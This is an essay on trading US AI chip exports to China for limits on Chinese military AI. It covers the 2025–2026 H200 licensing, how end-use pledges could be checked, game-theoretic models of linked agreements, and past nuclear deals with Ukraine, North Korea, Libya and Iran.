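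In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records showing how the Bureau had been applying the rule. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Bureau approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

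All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. They could still qualify, because the list does not bar them from buying chips and the licensing rule uses its own definition of a military end user. The Pentagon also added some recipients to the list only after the Bureau had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Distinguishing between a listed company and a military end user is defensible, because a firm as large as Tencent can have military ties and still use most of its data centres for games and messaging. But the distinction only works if someone can tell which data centres serve the military.

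The Bureau may not have had much time to find out. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) adds that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling, but does not say whether the Bureau approved those requests.

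### What a check could detect

A buyer could break the pledge in several ways, and some would leave much more evidence than others.

| Breach | What might reveal it | How the buyer could avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to a military site | A visit, a location check, or satellite images of a large new facility | Move them in small batches |
| Letting a military user rent the chips | Customer records or a whistleblower | Rent through a front company |
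| Giving the military a model trained on the chips | Procurement documents or a leak | Copy the model privately, with no hardware moving |

Satellites would reveal the first breach only if it were large. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same processing power, so Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of about 10,000 chips should roughly apply to it too. In August 2026, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance had each recently received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A shipment of that size would probably be visible in one purpose-built facility that nobody was trying to hide, but not if the buyer divided it among ten buildings. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre's users are soldiers.

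Location checks could help with the smaller batches. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. This would detect a chip moved from Shanghai to a base in the far west, but not one moved across the city.

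Features such as location tracking, which would make Washington more willing to sell chips, are also likely to make Beijing less willing to accept them. After a White House official, Michael Kratsios, suggested in 2025 that Nvidia's chips could carry location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether the H20 was a security risk, Gordon reports. Nvidia answered that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and back doors".

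Renting and the copying of models are even harder to detect. The Bureau would have to recognise a front company on a list that the buyer had helped to write or, for a copied model, learn that a file had been passed on. Bresnick found that DeepSeek's models appear in Chinese military procurement documents, so outsiders do sometimes learn of military use. But they learn of it only afterwards, and only while the military keeps publishing the documents.

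An invented example shows how weak occasional visits are. Suppose that chips go to 50 sites, that officers visit five of them at random each year, and that an announced visit to a site breaking the pledge has a 50 per cent chance of finding evidence. The chance of catching a given violator is then 5 per cent a year, or about 14 per cent over three years. With 25 visits a year, the three-year chance would be about 58 per cent.

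The end-use pledge thus protects reasonably well against large, careless diversion of chips but poorly against patient diversion. Its more basic limitation as a model for trading chips for military restraint is that it reduces the harm the sale itself might do without requiring anything of the Chinese armed forces in return. A government that wanted such restraint would have to obtain it separately from Beijing, and would have even less access to verify it.

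### Why the payment has lost value

Beijing began discouraging purchases almost as soon as Washington allowed them. In August 2025, in the week Trump confirmed the 15 per cent deal, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned companies against using Nvidia chips for government-related work. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the H20 neither advanced nor safe. When Trump approved the H200 that December, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from domestic subsidies, according to FDD.

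David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That description was out of date by the following quarter, when sales totalled $2.4 billion, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

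By then about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to the mainland, AsiaOne reports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so from Washington's point of view a large quantity of chips had already arrived, even though Beijing was declining to take most of them. The licensing records are a poor guide to where the chips are, because the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

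Chinese companies are short of computing power, and in 2025 Wang expected them to keep buying American chips regardless of official guidance. The Chinese government, however, wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and every large Nvidia order takes business from Huawei. As a compromise, it has issued import licences case by case. Each company may import a limited number of chips and must keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

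In a bargain over military AI, the government's view would matter more, because it would be making the promise. The 3.4 million chips that companies sought are evidence of commercial demand, but only weak evidence that Xi would restrict his armed forces to satisfy it. In the hypothetical exchange of chips for a limit on weapons, the deal failed because the buyer came to value the chips less, and something similar seems to have happened with the H200.

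Beijing's coolness toward the H200 could also be a negotiating position. A government that wanted Nvidia's newer chips, or the machines to make its own, might well refuse the H200 in the hope of a better offer. The machines fit China's aims better than finished chips do, because they would help its industry instead of competing with it. They would also be much riskier for Washington to provide, because a factory can keep producing after relations worsen. It would still need spare parts and servicing, though, which would leave the supplier with some leverage.

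Trade officials have shown little sign of testing any of this. Greer said that the Beijing summit in May 2026 had not covered chip controls, and he later said the same of the September talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the controls were still in dispute after the leaders met in Shenzhen.

### Should chips be on the table?

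It is hard to find anyone in either country who publicly proposes selling chips to China in return for limits on its military AI. The best-known related idea is Chips for Peace, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and coordinate, including through hardware controls, to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The proposal pairs restraint with benefits, but it covers advanced AI in general and has little to do with weapons.

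Others think the controls themselves are the obstacle. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo argued in 2025 that treating AI as a race to be won was feeding rivalry and hindering cooperation on its dangers. China's government made a similar complaint in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI. This position may help explain why no Chinese scholar is prominently associated with a direct exchange of military limits for chips, since a government that thinks Washington should lift the controls anyway has no reason to offer anything in return.

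The case for offering chips rests on five claims:

1. China wants the chips enough to accept limits on its military AI.
2. The limits would add more to American security than the chips would take away.
3. Washington would find out if China cheated, and could respond.
4. Washington could deliver what it promised.
5. Washington could not get the same limits for less.

It is disputed whether China wants AI chips enough to accept serious limits in exchange. Those who think it does can point to the protest in Geneva in 2024, the demands for equal treatment in August 2026 and the threatened countermeasures that November. On this view, China will not accept serious limits while the United States denies it hardware, because it would be agreeing to stay behind. Sceptics reply that Beijing is turning chips away, and that Xi endorsed human control of nuclear launch in Lima while US chip export controls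 were in place. Supporters can answer that the Lima promise required almost nothing. China evidently does not insist on chips before making an easy promise, but nobody has found out what it would want for a hard one. H200s alone would probably not be enough.

Most American opponents of trading chip access for limits on military AI start by disputing that the limits would be worth more than the chips. FDD argues that American components have already helped China's military AI to grow, and that Chinese forces are putting AI into autonomous weapons such as the "robotic wolves" that appeared in an amphibious landing exercise in October 2025. Chris McGuire has argued that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that US export controls are therefore working.

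If McGuire is right, China would value the chips highly, but the seller would give up a lot by supplying them. If Huawei is catching up, the seller would give up little, but China will not concede much in return. Supporters of a trade need a middle case, in which the chips are worth a lot to Chinese companies and fairly little to the Chinese military. This may be the case, since several military uses do not need advanced chips, so the armed forces might gain less from a sale than internet companies would. But then withholding chips would also be a weak way to restrain the military.

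Some supporters of chip sales argue instead that selling is good for the United States whatever China does in return, as Lutnick's remark about addiction implies. This is a reasonable argument for selling chips, but it weakens the US bargaining position. If China has heard that the United States wants the sale for its own reasons, it will see no need to add a military concession.

**Washington would find out about cheating and could respond.** Those who expect China to cheat cite chip-smuggling cases. In one, the Justice Department announced arrests over an alleged Houston ring dealing in H200s and other chips shortly before Trump approved the H200 for sale to China. Supporters reply that licensed sales would at least come with paperwork, named customers and a supplier that could stop deliveries.

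The claim that Washington could enforce a deal by stopping deliveries is probably the weakest of the five. Stopping deliveries works less well as time passes. Suppose that China receives 200,000 chips a year. If Washington cut off supplies after the first year, China would have 200,000 chips at the end of the second year instead of 400,000, a loss of half. If it cut them off after the fourth year, China would have 800,000 at the end of the fifth instead of a million, a loss of only a fifth. Ageing weakens this effect somewhat, because old chips lose value as better ones appear. Small deliveries over a long period would also leave China with more to lose at each stage. But Washington would have to detect a violation before it could respond, and a hidden change in a drone's software would be much harder to find than a missing crate of processors.

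Washington could supply the chips, but its policy has changed often. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it banned the H20, licensed it, allowed the much stronger H200 and then restricted rented access. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the revenue deal suggested that "political whim" now determined what China could buy. She was worried about the effect on export controls, but Beijing also has reason to worry, since it could restrict a weapons programme and then lose the chips when US policy next changed.

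Congress adds to the risk. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to any precedent for licensing technology that would improve China's AI. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said the deal signalled that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, predicted that Congress, the media and officials would push back and discourage further loosening. The publication of the licensing records and the November rule fit his prediction, although they took more than a year and came after the H200 decision.

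A company planning a data centre needs to know that chips will keep coming for years. Supporters of trading chip access could argue that a wary seller should want an arrangement Washington can easily withdraw from, and that the rare earth truce has survived on short renewals. But that truce pauses a paper restriction, and such a pause can be useful even if it lasts only two months.

Matt Sheehan's "parallel" approach, which MacCarthy and Schonander share, directly challenges the assumption that Washington could not get the limits for a smaller concession. If each country takes precautions out of self-interest, neither has to offer the other anything in return, and a dispute over chips cannot undo the precautions. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, announced days after a new chip rule, fits their argument quite well.

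Under their approach, states would take precautions in parallel, but each only as far as its own interest goes. That may be enough to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch. It is unlikely to produce a cap on military computing power or a ban on a weapon that generals want, which are the commitments a rival might have to offer something to get. Sheehan's side could fairly answer that no one yet knows how to check such commitments, so there is nothing to bargain for at present. McGuire, by contrast, wants mutual constraints. In exchange for Chinese restrictions on AI, the United States would accept its own, which would not strengthen Chinese forces in the way that chips might.

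Renting out computing power would meet some of the objections to selling chips. If Chinese companies used chips in a third country, under an operator that both governments trusted, Washington could end access within hours and no stock of chips would build up in China. The operator would also know who its direct customers were. But trained models could still be copied out of the data center, and Beijing would have to accept much of the dependence it has been trying to escape.

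For now, Washington is tightening China's access to AI computing power. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more computing power than the November rule allows without a licence have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one or face future export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster. The administration will therefore have to start deciding by 17 February 2027 how much rented access Chinese companies may keep, whether or not it asks Beijing for anything in return.

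## What makes a linked agreement hold

No court could make the United States or China keep a promise about military AI. An agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps its promises because it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. Linking military AI to another issue can give each side more to lose from a breach, but it also puts the other issue at risk.

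### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose that two states agree to limit their autonomous weapons. If one cheats, the other finds out within a year and stops cooperating for good. The cheater gets one year's advantage, then loses the benefits of the agreement in every later year. It does better to keep the agreement if

g ≤ c × d/(1 − d)

- g is the one-time gain from cheating.
- c is what continued cooperation is worth to the state in each period (here a year), compared with having no agreement.
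- d is the weight the state gives to the next period, between 0 and 1. If d is 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 80 per cent of the same benefit now.

The fraction d/(1 − d) is the total weight a state gives to all future years of cooperation. With d at 0.8, next year's cooperation counts for 0.8, the following year's for 0.64, and so on, for a total of 4. The state therefore compares the gain from cheating with four times the yearly value of cooperation. A government fighting for survival, with a d of 0.5, would multiply by only 1. The other state has to pass the same test with its own numbers, since either can end the deal.

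### Pooling two agreements

In the invented example below, the two states also trade chips for minerals. The numbers are for one state, with d at 0.8.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Yearly value of cooperation | Value of future cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restraint alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | Fails |
| Chip trade alone | 4 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Both, pooled | 14 | 5 | 20 | Both hold |
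| Chip trade alone, after it loses value | 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 | Holds |
| Both, pooled, after chip trade loses value | 14 | 3.2 | 12.8 | Both fail |

An agreement on AI restraint fails on its own because a state gains 10 by cheating and loses only 8. The chip trade holds on its own because a state would gain 4 by cheating and lose 12. Under pooled enforcement, a breach on either issue ends cooperation on both, so a state that cheated would cheat on both at once. It would gain 14 and lose 20, so it keeps both promises.

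If the state's own chip industry improves and the yearly value of the trade falls to 1.2, the trade would still survive alone, but the pooled deal fails and ends the trade too. This happens whenever the yearly value of the trade is between 1 and 1.5. Below 1 the trade would fail even alone, and above 1.5 the pooled deal holds.

The earlier exchange of chips for a weapons limit differed slightly, because neither half could exist without the other. If those numbers repeated every year, B would save 4 by ignoring the limit for a year while the chips kept arriving. But it would then lose 3 a year, a loss worth 12, so it would keep the deal.

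The idea of pooling comes from the economics of competition. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied firms that meet in several markets. These firms may be able to keep prices high in a market where each is tempted to undercut the others, because a price war would spread to a market where they have more to lose. Pooling depends on this kind of difference between markets, and Neubauer (1999) explains that it changes nothing if the firms and markets are all the same. Two AI limits like the one in the table would therefore still fail if pooled, with 20 to gain and 16 to lose.

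In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) applies this reasoning to governments and adds domestic politics. A breach abroad can end cooperation at home, and vice versa. For instance, a president who had promised chipmakers access to a foreign market would have another reason to keep the deal that opened it. Lohmann also identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

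According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 1999), whether pooling helps also depends on how the issues affect each other. If two issues are substitutes, pooling strengthens the threat because losing both hurts more than the sum of the two separate losses, as when a country loses both its gas suppliers in the same winter. If the issues are complements, each is worth less without the other, so losing the second adds little to the punishment. Spagnolo suggests that governments may then do better to delegate the issues separately. Spagnolo's later paper, *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (2001), examines how many issues each self-enforcing agreement should cover and whether trade rules are right to restrict retaliation across issues.

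Chips have a particular drawback as the second issue because they could increase the gain from cheating on weapons. If the supply of chips raised the gain from breaking the AI limit from 10 to 17, the total gain from cheating would be 21, and the pooled deal would fail even with the trade at its full value.

The example also assumes that cooperation never resumes after a breach, but in practice both states would soon want to trade again. To deter cheating on both issues, they would have to be ready to stop all cooperation for at least six years, compared with two years to deter cheating on the chip trade alone. If Washington is as reluctant to act on violations as the National Institute for Public Policy argues, Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep up a six-year cutoff.

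### Disputes that spread

Pooling two agreements puts both at greater risk even if nobody cheats. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance a year of a false alarm serious enough to end it. If the agreements are separate, each has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If a false alarm on either ends both, that chance falls to about 36 per cent. False alarms would probably be more common in military AI than in trade, because outsiders can struggle to tell whether a system malfunctioned or followed an order.

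Disputes between the United States and China only sometimes spread to other issues. In 2024, Beijing suspended arms control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. After the American chip rule of November 2026, it threatened countermeasures but then extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports.

The two states could limit the damage by linking only part of their trade. If the value of the linked trade and the gain from cheating on it shrink in proportion to the share linked, a quarter of the chip trade is just enough to support AI restraint. Linking half leaves a margin of 2 and protects the other half from quarrels over weapons. But restraint then fails once the yearly value of the whole trade drops below 2, compared with 1.5 if all of it is linked.

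States could also keep a safety commitment separate from trade, so that it continues whatever happens to trade. This suits promises that are easy to keep. If breaking a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would gain a state 1 but lose it the other state's matching promise, which is worth 2 a year, or 8 over time, the promise holds without a link to trade.

It is better to leave such a promise out of a pool, even though the loss from breaking it far exceeds the gain. Adding it to the pooled deal that failed in the table would appear to rescue that deal, with 15 to gain from cheating and 20.8 to lose. But the deal would then depend on a threat to abandon human control of nuclear weapons over a trade dispute, and hardly anyone would believe that threat.

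A separate track gives up leverage. Without that leverage, a limit on weapons that generals want, such as the AI restraint in the table, would not survive.

### Deliveries that cannot be undone

A state that has already received everything it was promised has less reason to keep its side of a deal. If all the chips in the example arrived in the first year, the state receiving them would have no future trade to lose. It would then gain 10 from cheating on AI restraint and lose 8, as it would without the link.

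Delivering chips in stages leaves the recipient with something to lose if it breaks the agreement. The supplier could release each shipment only after another year of restraint, with larger shipments later on. But the recipient would have to give up weapons now for chips that may never come, so it would probably offer less restraint or ask for more chips. Staging also works less well as the recipient's stock of chips grows.

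The state that limits its weapons has the same problem if it cannot reverse the limits. If it scraps a drone factory and the shipments stop, it has lost the factory for nothing. Pausing production would be less risky for that state than scrapping the factory, and renting out computing power would be less risky for the supplier than selling chips.

But reversible steps are worth less to the side receiving them. Companies planning data centres need a lasting supply, and a temporary halt at a rival's factory does little to reassure a general. Either side might also reverse a step for reasons unrelated to the deal.

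### Payments that lose value

When the payment loses value, the states could replace it if they noticed in time. A fixed term gives them an occasion to do this. A two-year deal that first provided finished chips could be renewed with chipmaking equipment or tariff cuts instead. In a permanent deal, the side satisfied with the old terms would have little reason to reopen them.

A fixed-term deal is harder to sustain near its end, when there is less future cooperation to lose. In the last year of the original pooled deal, a state would compare the 14 it could gain by cheating with 20 multiplied by the chance of renewal (assuming that a renewed deal would continue indefinitely). To keep complying, it would need to think renewal at least 70 per cent likely. If both states were certain that the deal would end, each would want to cheat in the final year. Expecting this, they would have no reason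 to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start.

Short terms have worked for the US-China truce on rare earths and blacklists, but they would suit a weapons limit less well because a few months of secret development could leave one side with a lasting advantage.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Suppose a state can hide a breach of the AI limit for two years. It gains 10 in the first year and another 10 in the second, which is discounted to 8, for a total of 18. The punishment starts a year later than before, so its discounted value falls from 20 to 16. The pooled deal now fails because the gain from cheating exceeds the punishment, even though the value of the trade has not changed.

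A larger payment could make up for the delay, but a recipient that cheated would still receive it until someone found out. Tying each shipment to an inspection would help if inspectors could find the breach. They often could not find breaches of a limit on software, and a clean report might then give the supplier false confidence. The states would do better to limit something visible, such as the number of drones, even though this would restrict more than they intended.

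### A new government that wants out

A state that is happy with an agreement may still cheat now if it expects the other side to leave later. A one-in-ten chance each year that a new foreign government will withdraw lowers d from 0.8 to 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). Future cooperation is then worth about 12.9, less than the 14 the state could gain by cheating, though the chip trade would still hold on its own.

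Fixed terms may help here too, because a new government that dislikes a deal can wait for it to lapse. If it leaves early instead, reversible steps limit what the other side loses. But both also make leaving easier, and the prospect of an easy exit is part of the reason the deal's future benefits are worth less. A government can try to bind its successors with a treaty, but the evidence that this prevents breaches is weak.

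### Evidence from alliances

Most of these design ideas rest on theory, but there is statistical evidence on linkage and fixed terms. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 cases, the alliance ended when a member broke a major promise or left early. In another 75, the members renegotiated their main obligations. Only 47 alliances ran to their planned end. Another 33 ended because a member lost its independence to an outside power, and the remaining 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by new alliances with the same main obligations.

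Almost half of the alliances also included nonmilitary promises, such as economic cooperation, territorial settlements or guarantees of minority rights. Leeds and Savun estimated how these promises and other features affected the risk that an alliance would end in a particular way at a given time.

| Feature or change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Agreement includes non-military cooperation | Risk of violation 62% lower |
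| Agreement has a specific term | Renegotiation 168% more likely, no clear effect on violation |
| Agreement needed formal ratification | No clear effect on violation |
| Agreement requires close military coordination in peacetime | Risk of violation 102% higher |
| A member's share of world power changes by more than 10% | Risk of early ending 88% higher |
| A member's political institutions change | Risk of early ending 53% higher |

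If an alliance without such promises had a 5 per cent chance of violation each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of ending that way within ten years. With the promises, the 62 per cent reduction in yearly risk would lower the ten-year chance to about 17 per cent. The result for fixed terms fits the idea that they give states an occasion to adjust a deal. Both kinds of change in the table could alter what an alliance is worth to its members.

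But friendlier states may be more likely to add other subjects to their alliances, and they would probably have kept their promises anyway. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of an agreement's design from the circumstances that led leaders to choose it. Their results also cover only whether the military promise survived, not how often a quarrel over it destroyed the linked trade, which is the main danger of pooled enforcement.

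Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studies alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Buffer states are prone to invasion, so other states are reluctant to defend them and their allies have strong reasons to abandon them. Those whose alliances included trade provisions experienced fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, fewer attacks by third parties, and less invasion and occupation than those whose alliances did not.

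Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, overstates the case for rivals when it concludes that linkage should be useful in nearly any context. A buffer state and its ally want to stop the same invader, and the ally loses a trading partner if the invader succeeds. But the United States and China would be promising each other restraint, and each might gain from the other's weakness. The allies may also have offered trade provisions mainly to the buffer states they already valued most.

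Evidence from alliances suggests that democracies are more likely than non-democracies to keep their commitments when the government changes. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) analyses two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. A change in the groups in society that support a leader was associated with leaving alliances early in non-democracies, but had no effect in democracies.

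### Evidence from arms control

America's record on arms control treaties is less reassuring than this result for democracies. Between 1963 and 2021, the United States made 24 decisions on such treaties. It supported the treaty in 15 cases and rejected it, failed to ratify it or left it in the other nine. It announced its withdrawal from three treaties in force: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001, the INF Treaty in 2018 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. All three announcements came under Republican presidents.

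Comparing the cases on four conditions helps explain the pattern. The conditions are the president's party, the strength of conservative senators, whether the treaty was one-sided, and whether the Cold War was over. Two combinations account for eight of the nine refusals and withdrawals:

- In five cases, there was a Republican president and a strong conservative group in the Senate.
- In three cases, there was a Democratic president and a treaty that American politicians saw as one-sided, either because other major powers stayed out or because Moscow had not behaved as they expected.

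The ninth, the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is harder to explain because all four conditions were the same when Washington agreed to a new nuclear reduction treaty with Russia shortly afterwards. This kind of comparison finds combinations of conditions that fit past cases and does not estimate the chance of a future withdrawal. It also leaves out times when Washington stayed in a treaty without having to make a decision, and agreements that a president can make without the Senate's approval. A political commitment like the one Treasury Secretary Bessent described after Shenzhen would not need that approval, so the comparison would not cover it.

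Still, it points to a difficulty for exchange linkage in Washington, where opponents can easily call a deal one-sided when each side gives something different. A treaty under which both countries scrap the same number of missiles is easier to defend than one in which China limits its drones and America sends it chips.

*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013), a dissertation, covers 43 arms control negotiations between 1946 and 2010 that involved the United States. Of these, 35 produced agreements, at least 12 of which were violated. Violations occurred in three of the 11 agreements that dealt only with nuclear weapons (27 per cent), and in one in seven of those that combined weapons limits with transparency measures, such as inspections or exchanges of data (14 per cent).

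The groups are too small to support strong conclusions. One more violation among the seven combined agreements would have raised their rate to 29 per cent, slightly above the rate for nuclear-only agreements. Student assistants researched and coded the cases, and Nelson notes that a second round of coding, to check consistency, would have been ideal. The violations range in severity from late notice of troop movements to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which broke the principles of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act.

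Nelson also scored each agreement from 0 to 7 for its breadth, meaning how many kinds of weapons or restrictions it covered, and for its transparency and communication measures. States were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored 4 or more, though only three agreements were in the highest group. The finding gives some support to adding inspections and data exchange to a military AI agreement, but it isn't evidence for or against adding chips or sanctions relief.

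Agreements may also last because they ask for little. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examined 29 European agreements since 1918 on conventional forces, meaning those without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Only seven changed the military status quo. Most left the stronger side as strong as before, or fixed a buffer zone where the fighting had stopped. In the self-enforcement condition, g is small when a promise matches what a state would do anyway. A promise that a person must launch any major military operation might therefore last for decades, but that would not make a ban on autonomous drones any more likely to last.

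## Nuclear deals that exchanged restraint for sanctions relief or other benefits

No government has yet accepted limits on its military AI in return for benefits, so the closest evidence comes from states that gave up nuclear work for fuel, aid or sanctions relief. Four of these deals have run long enough to judge.

| | Ukraine, 1994 | North Korea, 1994 | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
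| Restraint | About 1,900 long-range warheads sent to Russia | Plutonium production frozen | Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and longer-range missiles given up | At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium and 300 kg of enriched uranium |
| Benefit | Reactor fuel, debt relief, at least $175 million in aid, security assurances | 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors | End of US sanctions, normal relations | End of most nuclear-related sanctions, access to frozen funds |
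| Who delivered first | Both at once, in stages | North Korea, with oil soon after and reactors years later | Libya | Iran |
| What could be undone | The assurances | The freeze and the oil | The sanctions relief | Most of both sides' steps |
| Checking | Ukrainian monitors watched Russia dismantle the warheads | International inspectors at the main site | American, British and international inspectors | International inspectors, with daily access to the main enrichment sites |
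| How long it lasted | Transfers finished in 1996, assurances held until 2014 | Eight years | Relief lasted until 2011 | US relief for 28 months, Iranian limits for about three and a half years |
| Who ended it | Russia, by seizing Crimea | The US stopped the oil over secret enrichment, then North Korea ended the freeze | Western states, which imposed new sanctions and intervened in an uprising | The US, by withdrawing |

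### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had more long-range nuclear warheads than Britain, France and China combined. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), the Ukrainian government wanted security promises, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of scrapping the missiles and bombers, and acceptable conditions for destroying all of these weapons before it gave them up.

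The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed in Moscow to "simultaneous actions" in their *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994). Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. Officials later agreed on monthly schedules. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, before any fuel had arrived. If the fuel had never come, Ukraine would have lost about 3 per cent of its arsenal. The United States also advanced Russia $60 million because the ministry responsible for the fuel could not afford to start work.

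The presidents kept two of the terms secret by putting them in private letters. Ukraine's president did not want parliament to know that he had accepted a deadline of 1 June 1996. Russia did not want other former Soviet republics to learn that it was paying for shorter-range warheads it had already removed. It later agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukrainian energy debt. A hidden payment for the Lima or Shenzhen promises on AI might take a similar form.

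The exchange survived the election of a new Ukrainian president, Leonid Kuchma, in July 1994, and a dispute over the debt that nearly stopped the final shipments. The last trains left on 31 May 1996, one day before the deadline.

Russia could not deliver its security promises to Ukraine in monthly installments. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so American officials stated for the negotiating record that the weaker English word, "assurance", applied. If a party broke its promises, the parties had to consult each other, but they had to go to the UN Security Council only if the aggression involved nuclear weapons.

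Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukrinform's *Bitter lessons of Budapest Memorandum show that Ukraine needs reliable security guarantees* (2025) quotes Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, calling the memorandum "synonymous with a failed security arrangement".

Keeping the warheads might not have made Ukraine safer. Many were near the end of their service life, and Pifer argues that the new state could hardly have afforded to keep them. Russia had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

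### North Korea's reactors

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its working reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that could extract plutonium from the used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium was to supply fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept inspectors at Yongbyon and sealed the equipment.

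The freeze held for eight years, but the benefits came slowly. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing and were reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. The United States did little to ease trade restrictions until 2000. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

North Korea was meanwhile cheating by running a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the consortium suspended its oil shipments the next month. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting Yongbyon, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

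The inspectors had missed nothing at Yongbyon, but the deal gave them no right to search the rest of the country until construction of the new reactors was well advanced. When the United States suspected a secret underground site at Kumchang-ri, it had to negotiate a separate visit, and in 1999 its team found empty tunnels.

Critics of the deal point to North Korea's enrichment programme and its bomb. Defenders can point to the two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished and which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. The deal delayed one route to a bomb for a long time, though Washington had hoped for much more.

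### Libya's equipment

On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Pakistani smuggling network but was years away from a bomb. Within weeks, an American aircraft removed about 25 tons of equipment and documents, and a ship took far more in March 2004.

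The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. By then Libya had little left to withhold. In November 2009 it tried to use what remained as leverage, refusing to let a Russian aircraft collect about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in spent reactor fuel. Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to American diplomats that Libya had not received the benefits it expected. The fuel left Libya a month later.

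In 2011 Qaddafi's forces attacked an uprising. The Security Council imposed new sanctions, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him that October. Western governments had not formally promised to protect him, and they intervened over the uprising, not the weapons, so they did not strictly breach the deal. North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless said that the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Libya's new authorities later found chemical shells that Qaddafi had never declared, so he had not fully kept his side of the deal.

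### Iran's enrichment

Iran also acted first under its 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped some 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed the work on 16 January 2016, and the main sanctions ended that day.

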